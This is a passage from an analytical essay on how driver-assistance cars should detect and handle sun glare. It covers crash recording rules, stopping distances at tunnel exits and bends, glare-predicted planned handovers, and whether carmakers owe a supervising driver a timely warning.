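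**Recording** takes little storage if the car saves only the times of detection, alert, driver response and disengagement. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether a warning was late or the driver ignored it. However, recording raises privacy questions, and a maker may fear creating evidence against itself.

Regulators also need to choose the right recording period. At Level 2, UNECE requires makers to report a serious crash if the system was on in the five seconds before it. A crash ten seconds after disengagement would fall outside that period but within NHTSA's 15-second period. But UNECE also requires makers to report each year how far cars drove with the system active and how often it switched itself off after exceeding its limits. If makers split those totals by sun angle, regulators would have much of the information that the US crash reports lack.

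Adopting all these requirements at once would be expensive for cars without good side sensors or cabin cameras. Early detection, gentle slowing and a loud alert should come first because they need the least new hardware and help the most drivers. An automatic stop on the shoulder needs more equipment, but systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods should have it.

### When glare arrives within a second

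A tunnel exit is the hardest case. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel at 70 mph into a low sun, and a vehicle has stopped 100 metres beyond the exit. A driver who needs 148 metres to stop could not stop in time, even if alerted immediately. Hard braking takes only 70 metres, so the car could stop itself in time, but it would have to detect the vehicle within about one second, while its camera is still adjusting to the light.

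The car could solve the problem by slowing before it leaves the tunnel. A driver who responds in 2.5 seconds can stop within 100 metres from about 86 km/h. To reach that speed at the exit, the car would have to begin braking gently about 100 metres before it. To do this, it needs the location of the exit and the position of the sun in advance, which a map and a clock can provide.

A bend usually gives more notice. On a curve with a radius of 300 metres, a car at 100 km/h turns by about 5 degrees per second. The sun would take nearly five seconds to move from 25 degrees off the car's heading to straight ahead. A driver with a 2.5-second response needs 4.5 seconds at that speed, so an alert at 25 degrees would be just early enough. A hill or building could still hide the sun until much later in the bend.

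In either case, the system has to do something in the seconds before the driver takes over. Ceasing to steer at once would avoid wrong steering, which may be worse than none, but it is dangerous too. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that goes straight drifts 85 centimetres, a typical margin between car and lane line, in 41 metres. At 70 mph that takes 1.3 seconds, less time than most drivers need to respond.

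The camera may also still detect enough for the system to steer. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a lane line 10 metres ahead appears 8 degrees below the horizon, while the road 50 metres ahead is less than 2 degrees below it. A sun just above the horizon therefore often hides distant vehicles before it hides the nearest lane lines. A wet road can reverse this order by reflecting the sun from directly in front of the car.

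A half-blind system should therefore normally keep steering for a few seconds while it alerts the driver and slows down, because it has lost the distant detail it needs to maintain its speed. If it has also lost the nearby lane lines, it has to rely on a map, its motion sensors and its last good view of the lane. Those may be good enough for a short stretch, but small errors grow quickly. At 70 mph, a heading error of half a degree would use up the same 85 centimetres in about three seconds.

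### Planning the handover before the glare

The sun's path is predictable, so a car can often avoid an emergency handover. UNECE's Level 3 rules already treat events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, as planned events. The car must request a handover early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 70 mph, with a ten-second wait and a normal minimal risk manoeuvre, the request would have to come at least 435 metres before the event. UNECE does not list sun glare as a planned event, but a regulator could add glare that can be predicted from a map and the time.

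The method that Li and colleagues tested in Cambridge predicted to within three minutes when buildings or trees would block the sun. That is precise enough for a car that needs seconds of warning, because the sun moves by at most 0.75 degrees in three minutes. On the 300-metre bend, this error shifts the start of the glare by about 4 metres. The error matters more near buildings. With the sun 5 degrees high, it could move the edge of a 20-metre building's shadow by about 25 metres, or just under a second of driving at 70 mph. Asking the driver to take over half a minute ahead would easily cover either error.

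Before the driver sets off, the car could tell her that she will face a low sun between two junctions. About 30 seconds before the glare, it could ask her to take over and suggest that she lower the visor and wash the windscreen. She could put on sunglasses while the car was still steering with a clear view. If she didn't respond, the car would have time to slow down before glare impaired its camera. This much notice is not excessive, because Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who are not under time pressure can take more than 25 seconds to resume control.

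Clouds would make some of these requests unnecessary. If they covered the sun on half of all evenings, half of the requests would be unnecessary, and drivers would soon stop trusting them. The car could make fewer unnecessary requests by checking the brightness of the sky with its cameras shortly before asking. It could also issue only a reminder when it can't tell whether the sky will be clear, and keep the full request for clear evenings.

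A planned handover cannot replace degradation detection. The car cannot predict a reflection from a wet lorry, and a map made in summer may include shade from leaves that have fallen by December. Drivers might also come to assume that there is no glare when they get no takeover request. Glare prediction should supplement the camera checks and never disable them.

### Does a responsible driver still deserve a warning?

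One position is that carmakers owe a Level 2 driver no lead time. She has agreed to watch the road and take over without being asked, and SAE's definitions do not require the car to warn her. A guaranteed warning could also make her less careful, because a driver who always expects five seconds' notice has less reason to look for problems herself. That would make a failure the car does not detect more dangerous. Carmakers also cannot honestly promise a warning before every handover, because their systems do not recognise every failure.

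The opposing view is that a driver can supervise only what she can observe. She can see that the sun is low, but not that the software has stopped tracking the car ahead. A system that is about to brake looks the same to her as one that has detected nothing, until it is nearly too late. If she waits to find out, she may not have enough distance left to stop, but if she intervenes every time the system might have failed, she is driving the car herself and gains little from the assistance.

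SAE's definitions establish who is responsible for each task, but they don't specify what equipment the driver needs to do hers. A manufacturer can have a duty to warn the driver even while she remains responsible. At Level 2, UNECE holds the driver responsible but still requires the manufacturer to allow for her reaction time. The US braking rule also requires a warning about obstructed sensors, even though the driver is responsible for braking.

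It is reasonable to worry that guaranteed warnings would make drivers careless, and no public experiment has tested how they would affect attention in glare over months of use. But test-track evidence suggests that warnings help at the moment of danger, since fewer drivers crashed when a more automated system asked them to take over. A maker can also limit overconfidence by keeping its driver monitoring strict and not advertising the warning as a guarantee.

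On balance, the case for requiring a timely warning is stronger, provided the car can reliably detect that its camera has lost its view. The alert should then come early enough for the driver to respond and brake. If the car can't detect the loss reliably, the driver can't depend on a warning, so the maker should reduce the speed, add a sensor or keep the system off when low sun is predictable.

The same distinction would help in judging fault after a crash. If the car warned the driver seven seconds before impact and she did nothing, most of the failure was hers. If the alert came half a second before impact, or not at all, she was still legally responsible but did not have the 148 metres she needed to stop.
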